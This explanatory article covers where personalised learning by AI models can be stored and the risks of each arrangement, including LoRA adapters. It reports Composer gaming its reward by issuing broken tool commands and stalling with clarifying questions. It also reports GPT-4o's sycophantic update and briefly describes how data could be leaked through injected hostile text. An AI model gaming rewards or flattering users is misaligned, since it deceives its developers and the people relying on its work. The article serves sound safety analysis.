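# Keeping personal adaptation out of shared AI model weights: local and open-weight copies and their risks

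## Where can a model keep what it learns from a user?

Personal adaptation means adjusting an AI model to one user's writing style, habits and the facts of their work. The company that runs the model can store these adjustments in the one set of weights it uses to serve everyone. Or each user can have a separate copy or add-on, stored on the company's servers or on the user's own phone or laptop. The choice affects privacy and how good the assistant is. It also affects safety because it determines who can test a model after it has changed and who can undo the change.

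These numbers are the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and each weight is the strength of one connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, when the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a person who opens the file sees only a very long list of numbers.

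### From training to release

Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then freeze the weights and release the model.

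A conversation normally does not change a model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in an online publication about AI, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on them. Some chatbots appear to remember their users, but Anthropic's Claude, for instance, relies on a separate database of notes from earlier chats, which it can consult much like an attached file. The company may decide to use feedback to train a later version, which is then tested again.

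Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they take in new knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that safety training sits in the same weights as everything else. If every piece of user feedback altered the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist and, according to Transformer, even well-meaning users would eventually erase much of its original training. Freezing the weights also means the developer's test results still apply, because people use the same model the developer tested.

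### Five places for a lasting update

Continual learning is learning that happens during use and leaves lasting changes in the weights or in stored memory. Systems do this to different degrees, and the changes can go in five places. For example, a freelance translator might have an assistant that drafts her emails. She writes curtly to agencies and warmly to old clients, and never uses exclamation marks.

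The assistant's maker could train the model on a user's sent mail, which would change the weights so that drafts come out in her style without any reminder. She could instead paste a few old emails into the context, the text the model can see during a session. The effect usually ends with the session unless software carries the text over. A third place is a memory store, a file or database outside the model. The software fetches relevant entries from it ("this agency pays late") into the context when needed, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The fourth place is the software that calls the model. For example, it might gain a step that checks her calendar before any draft mentions a date. The last is the set of tools the model can use, such as a lookup function for her price list.

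It is an open question which of these will hold most of what a model learns. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now treats continual learning largely as managing context. Text takes little space, is easy to correct, and leaves the model's existing abilities alone, whereas careless weight updates can damage them. But some things are hard to convey in notes, and writing style seems to be one of them. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*, built an email assistant much like the translator's and compared retrieval with fine-tuning on real mailboxes. Without fine-tuning, the models could use retrieved emails to write coherent messages with the right personal details, but they largely failed to match the user's style. Fine-tuning on the user's own mail consistently did better, and fewer than 100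 emails were enough for a convincing imitation. These were small models from 2024, with up to about eight billion weights, and a large current model may well pick up more style from examples in its context. Still, the result explains why people who want a personal assistant keep returning to fine-tuning.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already updates the weights of its commercial coding model, Composer, while it is in use, by training it on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals and calculates an adjustment to all the weights. It then runs a suite of tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In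 a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

### What makes an update more or less risky

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on learning agents, draws three distinctions between kinds of update, all of them matters of degree.

A bounded update keeps a copy within a set distance of the model the developer tested. Unbounded updates can add up until the original test results are a poor guide to how the copy behaves. This gradual movement away from the tested model is called drift.

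The places where a model keeps what it learns can also be readable or opaque. If the translator's assistant keeps a text file with the line "offer delivery by the next morning", she or a monitoring program can find the line and delete it. If the habit is stored in the weights, there is no such line to delete. A memory store can be opaque too. Google's Titans design, for example, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and that module is itself a neural network that updates its weights during use.

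Finally, an update can be individual or shared. A bad habit in one person's copy affects that person and the people she writes to, while one in shared memory or weights reaches every user. The essay treats opaque memories shared by many running copies as a risk in addition to the other two.

The essay acknowledges that readable text has a drawback too. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files can copy itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights. The essay still treats opaque shared memories as the greater worry, and that seems right for the translator's assistant, where the likely problem is a bad habit that nobody notices. Composer fits this scheme awkwardly because its updates are opaque and go to everybody, and mainly the test suite that each version has to pass keeps them within bounds.

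That safeguard depends on having few versions to test. Machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan asked how many continually learning models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote she gave again in February 2026. In one of her two hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In the other, half of all adults worldwide have a personal assistant that continually learns about their life, surroundings and preferences.

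Frequent updates multiply the versions that need safety testing. Cursor produces one every five hours, or about five a day. Five hundred companies with an update a minute would produce 720,000 a day, and the second scenario involves billions of separate assistants. Safety tests before release examine a static model, and Chan argues that their results may not hold if the model keeps changing. She adds that current test methods cost too much to run continually.

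### Five arrangements

Most designs for a model that learns from its users are versions of five arrangements. Two of them use an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored in a separate file. The developer trains the adapter while the shared core, the one set of weights that serves all users, stays frozen. The table describes how each arrangement typically works, though real products vary.

| Arrangement | Who holds the user's data | Who can change the weights | Who can inspect them | Who can undo a change |
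|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core that learns from everyone | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, for all users at once |
| Hosted adapter | Provider | Provider, with data from the user | Provider | Provider, or the user if the service allows it, for one user at a time |
| Adapter on a vendor-controlled device | User, on the device | Software that the vendor permits | Vendor for the core; access to the adapter depends on the design | Vendor through system updates; user if the vendor offers a reset |
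| Open-weight copy under the user's control | User | User | User | User only |
| Copies that exchange updates | Each user | Each user, and whoever combines the updates | Each user for their own copy; the combiner for what it receives | Each user for their own copy; nobody alone for the whole group |

The translator's assistant would work differently in each place. Suppose it has learned her style and also a habit she does not want. She accepted several rush jobs during one busy week, and its drafts now promise delivery by the next morning.

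In the first arrangement, her emails and corrections go to the provider, along with everybody else's. Her style would probably be lost in the averaging. Jackson and colleagues report that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show any progress, so one person's dislike of exclamation marks would have little effect. The rash promises would spread only if many users rewarded them, but then they would appear in everyone's drafts. The provider could fix this for all users at once by restoring an earlier version.

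With a hosted adapter, the provider keeps a small file for her on its servers and loads it whenever she writes, so the model retains her style. Google's Vertex AI platform offers businesses this kind of adjustment for its Gemini models, and Transformer compares the memory one adapter needs to that of a short iPhone video. The provider can delete the adapter and train a new one without the data from the busy week, and this won't affect other customers. However, her correspondence is still stored on the provider's servers.

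In the third arrangement, the mail stays on the user's own phone or computer and the model runs there too, though the vendor may still control which weights it loads. Apple ships an on-device model with about three billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights here), and for a time it let app developers attach adapters to it. These adapters served an app rather than one person, so they are only the closest existing example to the translator's case, but they show that the vendor can keep control. Apple's training toolkit produced adapters for one specific version of the system model, and developers had to retrain them whenever that model changed. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked for the toolkit version for OS 27 and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that release. If the translator's assistant had depended on an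 adapter, a system update would have removed both her style and the bad habit, even though her data had never left the device. Apple (2026) now offers developers a framework called Core AI for running their own custom models on the device.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Nicolicioiu and colleagues designed their program for this kind of model. The program first has the downloaded model write, for each email the user has sent, a short instruction that might have produced it. It then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, so that an instruction like "set up a meeting on Wednesday" yields an email in the user's voice. Training usually takes under an hour on a single graphics card, and the result runs on a laptop. For everyday use, the program merges the adapter into the model's weights, so the translator would have to go back to the original download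 or a saved copy to remove the promises.

A user who runs her own copy of an open-weight model has to apply any correction herself. A company that serves a closed model can send a correction to all its users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights or guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists three safeguards that leading closed developers often rely on: training, filters that classify content, and enforcement of usage policies. A downloaded copy keeps the effects of the training, but the user decides whether to run any filters, and the developer has no account to suspend.

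In the last arrangement, the translator belongs to a cooperative whose members want their assistants to learn from one another without pooling confidential client mail. Each computer trains on its owner's mail and sends only weight changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a shared model. This method is called federated learning. If several members had a busy week, the habit of promising too much could spread to colleagues who never wrote such an email, and the translator can restore only her own copy.

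### Separate, local and open

The table also shows that three properties often treated as one do not always occur together. An update is separate if it stays out of the weights that serve other people. A model is local if it runs on the user's own hardware, and open if anyone can download its weights.

A hosted adapter is separate, but it is neither local nor open. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* promises app developers direct access to the model behind Apple Intelligence. That model is local, but Apple decides what it contains, and it need not learn anything about the device's owner. Building on an open model does not guarantee that the result is separate or local. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 uses the same open-source checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download that checkpoint, but Cursor's customers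 use the version that Cursor has trained further and serves to them.

Most developers who publish a model's weights keep its training code and data private, and some attach restrictive licences, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source" for such models.

Using a separate copy of an open model does not always keep personal data on the user's machine either. Nicolicioiu and colleagues designed their assistant to run entirely on the user's own machine, but they also showed that it can be fine-tuned on a free Google Colab instance, which runs in Google's cloud. A translator without a suitable graphics card might well choose that option, and she would then have to upload her mail to Google to train the assistant.

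## What goes wrong when one shared model learns from all its users?

The argument for keeping personal updates out of the shared core has four premises. An update to the core reaches every user. Some of the users the model learns from are hostile, careless or easily flattered. A model that learns confidential material from one customer may reveal it to another. Once training has mixed one person's contribution into the weights, the provider can hardly remove it. Someone who accepts all four will want to put personal updates in an adapter or a separate copy instead.

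An update to a shared model reaches every user by definition. This isn't an objection by itself, since a correction spreads as fast as a mistake, but it increases the harm a bad update can do. When OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, 500 million people were using the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company finished the rollout within two days. The danger of shared learning depends on how often such changes go wrong.

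### Hostile users: Microsoft's Tay

The usual example of hostile users ruining a model is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after more than 96,000 tweets. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune magazine that Tay had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms about a prominent game developer.

Microsoft itself suggested that Tay had picked this up from the people it talked to. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company said in a statement quoted by Ingram. Microsoft had advertised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. But the company released few details of how Tay worked, and it is unclear whether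 Tay's weights changed while it was online.

Many of Tay's worst tweets simply repeated what users told it to post. A 2016 press report in the AI Incident Database notes that anyone could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever came next. A later account there claims that Tay also absorbed some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. Both mention the same example, in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler.

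That reply could equally have come from the data Microsoft used before launch. *TayAndYou*, a sceptical analysis on a machine-learning blog, argues that this data was already toxic and that many of the replies that drew attention, witty or offensive, were near-exact repeats of older messages. One admired joke repeated a response from a month earlier. The blogger thinks it entirely possible that Tay did no learning after launch. He had to guess at Tay's design, so his analysis isn't conclusive either, but Tay is poor evidence that hostile users can rewrite a shared model in a day. Microsoft had given the public a bot that copied text on command and posted far too much for anyone to check.

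Hostile users may still corrupt a shared model in other ways. The danger is greater in federated learning, because the coordinator does not control the devices that send it updates. For models that a single company trains and serves, ordinary users who meant no harm have caused the better-documented problems.

### Flattered users: the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

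OpenAI trains such updates partly with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

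Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each of these changes, including the use of ratings, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

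OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the update with everyone else, those users seemed to like it. No evaluation before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, so OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the positive test results. It chose to launch the update, and later called that decision wrong.

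The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trained this update as a batch, tested it and had people try it out, rather than updating the model continuously. Defenders of shared learning recommend this procedure. The A/B test failed because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it favoured much the same quality that the new reward signal had favoured in training, and a test that relies on users' approval will not reveal that they approve of the wrong thing. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, treat behaviour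 problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Polite users, and a problem that separation does not solve

Feedback can mislead even without flattery, because customers often thank an assistant that has failed them, out of politeness or because they don't know it failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when training counts such thanks as success. He added an adapter to small language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights) and had them work for simulated users by day. Each night he trained the adapter on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as successes. He ran this 127 times, with some runs lasting a simulated year.

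In one version the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. On a shopping task with users who reacted as real people do, it counted users who politely gave up as successes, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs with this judge stayed close to the results of a judge that knew the true outcome. Their results then declined, apparently because there were too few lessons, though the lessons were still clean. Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping task, the share of failures among the lessons predicted how well the model ended up, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that more failures always went with a worse result).

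A customer-service task was harder because the simulated customer saw the conversation but not the company's database, and so could not tell whether, for example, the agent had really changed a booking. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of what it passed on for training was failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

The experiment used tiny models and simulated people, so the percentages won't carry over to commercial systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size, since a reaction cannot contain information that the user never had. It doesn't depend on sharing either, since every model in the experiment had its own adapter and this did not prevent the bad lessons. Separation might even make them worse, because one excessively polite customer has little influence among millions in a shared model, whereas a personal copy may have nobody else to learn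 from. OpenAI similarly found that ChatGPT's memory of a user added to the sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Bad feedback is therefore a weaker reason for separate copies than it first seems. A separate copy limits how many people the feedback can affect, but it doesn't protect the user who gave it.

### Confidential material from other customers

The translator from the previous section has typed her rates into the assistant, along with the fact that a certain agency will pay 20% more for weekend work. One of her competitors uses the same assistant. If the shared core learns from her sessions, he might one day ask what to charge that agency and get an answer based on her figures. This could happen without him breaking into anything, and perhaps without either of them ever knowing.

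Stealing data through an assistant is much harder when the model's weights are frozen. An attacker today generally has to get three things into the same session: the confidential material, hostile text that tricks the model, and a way to send data out. Companies can protect themselves by keeping at least one of these away from the other two. A shared model that learns from its customers would remove this protection, because the confidential material would already be in the weights when the attacker opened his own session. Customers would also have to trust everything the model had learned from other people, including people who wanted to mislead them.

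The likelihood of such a leak depends on how much the model learns from each session. Cursor trains Composer on reward signals from very large batches, so the model probably retains very little from a single customer's accepted edit. Training directly on customers' text is riskier because a model can learn to reproduce passages of it, much as Tay apparently repeated month-old messages. Neither of Cursor's posts about its training discusses whether such leaks occur.

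For current reward-based methods, then, the leakage premise is more a prediction than an established result. It becomes more convincing as models learn more from less data, which many researchers are working toward.

### Taking a contribution out again

The translator may later want the provider to remove what the model learned from her. If that learning were stored in an adapter, the provider would only have to delete a file. But Cursor's updates to Composer adjust all the weights at once, and no part of the adjustment comes from one customer alone.

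The provider could restore a version from before she contributed, or retrain without her data. OpenAI's rollback shows that restoring a version is practical when something has gone badly wrong for everybody, but it is too drastic a way to honour one person's request. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, there would be 144 versions in a month, and going back to the start of the month to remove one customer's contributions would also discard everyone else's from that month.

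It is also hard to tell what caused a change in a shared model's behavior. OpenAI knew exactly which changes it had made to GPT-4o, yet it offered only an early assessment that several of them may have contributed. Tracing a behavior to one user among millions would be far harder. Users also have little say over their feedback once they submit it. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of ChatGPT users in which 526 people, or 84.2% of respondents, had submitted feedback through the interface, which gave them no way to modify it later.

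This is the hardest of the four premises to dispute, but it may not matter much in practice. If a person contributed only a few clicks among billions, removing those clicks would make no noticeable difference. Removal matters when the model has kept something recognisable, such as the translator's rates, which is also when a leak is possible.

### The case for learning from everyone

These risks have to be weighed against what is lost when a model doesn't learn from its users. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies throw away their most valuable data. They train models on millions of tasks in artificial environments where a program can check the result. Patel thinks this training also requires a simulator that resets after each attempt, so that the model can try the same task thousands of times in parallel.

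Programming meets this condition, because a thousand copies of a model can each try to add the same missing feature to their own copy of some software. Winning a court case or building a business does not, because success may take months or years to establish and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision made the difference. Patel thinks much of what a model needs to know about such work appears only when people use the model for it. He estimates that serving users takes 30–50% of a company's computing power, which currently does little to improve the model.

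He also expects this learning to go into the weights. Text in the context would grow without limit as a model learned from more users, whereas training compresses experience, which helps the model apply it to new cases. The optimists he is answering think a context window large enough for six months of work would work just as well, and the question is still open.

Even if Patel is right about weights, it doesn't follow that the weights must be shared. The reason for pooling users' experience is that today's models learn so inefficiently that one user doesn't supply enough of it. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought expects AI systems to invent a learning method that needs far less data, and concludes that nobody would then have to collect millions of examples of every job. This is speculative, but with such a method a personal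 copy could learn a good deal from one person, which would somewhat weaken the case for pooling.

Patel wants models to absorb, among other things, the unwritten knowledge they encounter inside organisations, such as how the work really gets done and where it tends to go wrong. For many companies, this is the knowledge they'd least like a competitor to have. The more of it a shared model learned, the more realistic the leak described above would become.

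### What shared learning has achieved so far

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, is the simplest commercial example. It predicts what a programmer will do next and displays a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Each request may produce a suggestion, and the model can learn from whether the programmer accepts or rejects it.

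Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together, these figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and that the gain came mostly from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

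This method requires data from the version being trained. Each update makes the old data out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. The method relies on fast releases, which leave little time for testing between versions.

Composer, which writes and edits code at greater length, has the five-hour cycle described earlier. Besides the improvements in edits and complaints, Cursor found that latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. At first Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to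 fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for code, which often visibly fails when it's wrong, but much less plausible for relationship advice, where the user may never find out that the flattering answer was bad.

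Meta has done something similar with social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, trained with the help of user conversations. Meta released eight of them between July 2024 and April 2025, and seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of responses that followed a character's instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

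Nie and colleagues trusted raw user behaviour less than OpenAI had. They found it noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgments. Of the five user signals they list, they used two to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. Yet the goal was still engagement, so a chatbot that flattered people into talking longer would have done well, and seven days is a short time to notice any harm.

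All these figures come from the companies that sell the products. They are good evidence that shared learning can improve what a company measures. Whether users are better off depends on how well the company chose that measure.

### Can the provider filter and test its way out?

Defenders of shared learning can reply that a provider collects conversations in batches, filters out what it doesn't want, trains the shared model on the rest, and tests the result before releasing it.

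Filtering works well against crude attacks. Meta's pipeline removes conversations that raise privacy or safety concerns, discards near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, which would make it hard for a group of trolls to dominate a batch. Filters can also separate complaints that should apply to all users, such as wrong arithmetic or broken code, from matters of taste, such as a request to turn the answer into a poem. Human reviewers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) checked whether an AI evaluator had made this distinction correctly.

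Some feedback falls between the two. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single reply from a user can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. The translator's "too formal" might apply to letters to old clients but not to agencies. If a provider trains the shared core on that comment without working out when it applies, everyone else's letters to agencies may become less formal too.

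Testing helps when it draws on something other than the signal used in training. *CARE* (2026), a project to improve a customer-service model over five rounds in live use, takes the failures it trains on from inspected live conversations and its offline scores from a separate evaluation system, which includes a fixed set of 559 simulated cases. In seven regions, the new model and the one it is meant to replace serve different users at the same time, so a busy season or a change in the customers affects both. However, the main live measure is the share of four- and five-star ratings, and Kongsilp's grateful customers would also have given many of these high ratings.

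Better tests would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI now has a reason to run them. The remaining danger is a fault that users like and nobody has thought to measure. Cursor caught Composer's evasive questions because it was tracking the rate of edits. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time but was not measuring it in a way that could block a release.

Filters and tests are less effective against leaks. A filter can detect a password or a customer's name, but it can't easily identify an ordinary-looking sentence about weekend rates as a trade secret. Testers also don't know which facts to ask the model about. If someone withdraws consent after release, earlier testing won't remove her data from the weights. A provider that wants to learn from customers' confidential work, and to be able to remove what was learned when they leave, therefore still has good reason to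 keep that learning separate from the shared model.

Some providers are moving that way for commercial reasons. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit 500 million people and promised to let users choose from several. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from everyone else's.

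## How can a personal update be stored apart from the shared weights?

To keep one customer's data out of everyone else's model, engineers usually store only the difference between that customer's personal copy and the shared weights. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Storing a full copy for each customer would also keep the data separate, but a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a million copies would need 14,000 terabytes. Those copies would also be nearly identical, since training on a few hundred emails about rates and deadlines doesn't change what a model knows about French grammar.

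### How LoRA works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by matrices, which are tables of weights. In a model with seven billion weights, a typical matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of the same length.

Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust every entry in *W*. LoRA replaces *W* with

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

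and trains only *B* and *A*, while *W* stays frozen. *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, for example 8. When a list of 4,096 numbers arrives, *W* processes it as before. Alongside, *A* condenses the same list to eight numbers and *B* expands those eight into 4,096 again. The model multiplies this second result by *α*/*r* and adds it to the first. The constant *α* sets how strongly the update counts. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, for example, used *α* = 32 with a rank of 16, which doubles the effect of *BA*.

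Training normally starts with every entry of *B* set to zero, so the personal copy at first behaves exactly like the core. The training program then compares the model's output with text the user wrote, adjusts the entries of *A* and *B* to bring the two closer, and repeats this over the user's data.

*W* has about 16.8 million entries. *A* and *B* together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. If the developer attaches such pairs to 64 matrices, say two in each of 32 layers, the adapter has about 4.2 million values and takes up 8.4 MB at 16 bits each. A million such adapters take up 8.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Real adapters vary in size with the rank and the number of matrices they modify. Chen and colleagues used rank 16 on all the main matrices of a model with only 1.7 billion weights, and each adapter took up 35 MB.

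LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. Standard training programs keep two running averages for every weight they adjust, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that LoRA needs these averages only for the adapter's weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports training 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning and using a third of the memory.

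The adapter's low rank limits what it can express. At rank 8, *BA* can change a matrix's output in only eight independent directions, however much data the user supplies. Whether that is enough depends on how people differ. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers passed between its layers, shift when the prompt includes information about a user. On a task of writing titles for research papers, four of 4,096 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts, but reaching 95% took 203. Hidden states aren't weights, so these figures don't translate directly into a rank, but they suggest that a small adapter can capture the main ways users differ and will miss some of what is peculiar to one person.

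### Many users, one core

The provider doesn't have to run a separate model for each user, because most of the calculation is the same for everybody. If it did, small files would be of limited use.

A graphics processor that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that they fetch *W* once and apply it to many users' inputs together. With adapters, the output for user *i* is

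*Wx*ᵢ + (*α*/*r*)*B*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

and *W* is the same in every line of the batch. Only the second term differs, and it is cheap. For 50 users with the adapters from the worked example, the server would fetch 14 GB of core weights and 0.4 GB of adapters at each step. If the same 50 users had full copies, it would have to fetch 700 GB, because no two of them would share a matrix.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, points out that the users' adapters in the second term cannot join the single large multiplication that handles the core. Engineers have written special programs for them. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), another review, a system called Punica batches requests for different adapters on one processor, and a system called CARASERVE starts processing a request on the ordinary processor while the graphics processor loads the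 adapter. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine, partly by managing the adapters and the users' ongoing conversations in one pool of memory.

*LoRA Land* (2024) tested the idea in public with a website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of the model Mistral 7B to thousands of users from one graphics processor. The software fetched an adapter from storage when a request for it came in, and moved idle ones to slower memory. Each adapter handled a different task and had plenty of traffic. A personal adapter has a single user, who may write only two emails a day, so the server would have to load it again nearly every time. Loading speed therefore matters more for personal assistants than for most services that now use adapters.

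A provider can also add *BA* to *W* permanently. This removes the second term and any delay it causes, which is why the email assistant Panza merges its adapter for use on a laptop. Merging would be a mistake on a server, because each merged matrix is specific to one user and the provider would again have to store and fetch a full copy for each user.

Another drawback of adapters is that switching between them can force the model to reread earlier text. A model normally keeps a cache of its intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reread the text for every new word. *Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that the core and other adapters can't use a cache built with one adapter. If the translator's assistant switched from her personal adapter to one for checking contracts, it would have to reread the whole correspondence. The paper proposes an adapter that affects only the text after the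 point where the software switches it on, so it can reuse the core's cache for everything before.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Storage is therefore manageable, but a harder problem is that many users supply too little data to train even four million values well. Most research on this uses LaMP, a public benchmark in which a model has to imitate real people. Its tasks include predicting which of 15 tags a user would give a film, how many stars they would give a product, and what headline a journalist would write. The simplest method trains a separate adapter from scratch on each user's history. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to give that adapter a better starting point.

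*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from other people's adapters. The method groups users with similar histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each group, called an "anchor" user. For a new user, it averages the adapters of the two most similar anchor users, giving more weight to the closer match. It then freezes the result and trains a very small extra adapter on the new user's own history.

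On film tagging, with ten past films per user, this reached 44.4% accuracy, against 41.7% for an adapter trained from scratch. All the accuracies reported for this task are whole multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had 72 films and the lead was only two correct answers. Li and colleagues' comparison of the method's parts is more informative, and it indicates that much of the improvement came from adapters borrowed from other users. On product ratings, the average error was 0.35 stars with only the small personal adapter, 0.23 with only the borrowed adapters, and 0.20 with both. On headlines, the borrowed adapters alone scored 23.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the person wrote, and the full method scored 24.0.

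The newcomer's adapter is a separate file, but it contains something learned from two other users. If one of them asked the provider to delete their data, the provider would have to rebuild every adapter that drew on theirs. In *PRISP*, Park, Kim and Moon (2026) object to borrowing for this reason. In their method, a second neural network, trained in advance, reads a written description of the task and produces a complete adapter in one step. The program then inserts a small matrix *C* between *B* and *A*, so that the update becomes *BCA*, and trains only *B* and *C* on the user's ten most recent items. *C* starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so training starts from exactly the adapter that the second network produced.

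Park and colleagues' method, using a core model of 0.6 billion weights, scored 42.8% on film tagging, compared with 37.3% for an adapter trained from scratch. It also had the best average across six tasks, although putting an old example into the prompt worked better on two of them, paper titles and paraphrased tweets. The comparison was not quite even, because the rival methods had to learn each task from 50 examples, while Park and colleagues' method used a network that had already been trained. The method avoids using other people's data, and Park and colleagues describe it as free of privacy issues by design. However, the finished adapter still holds what it learned from its own user, and somebody who obtained the file could try to extract it.

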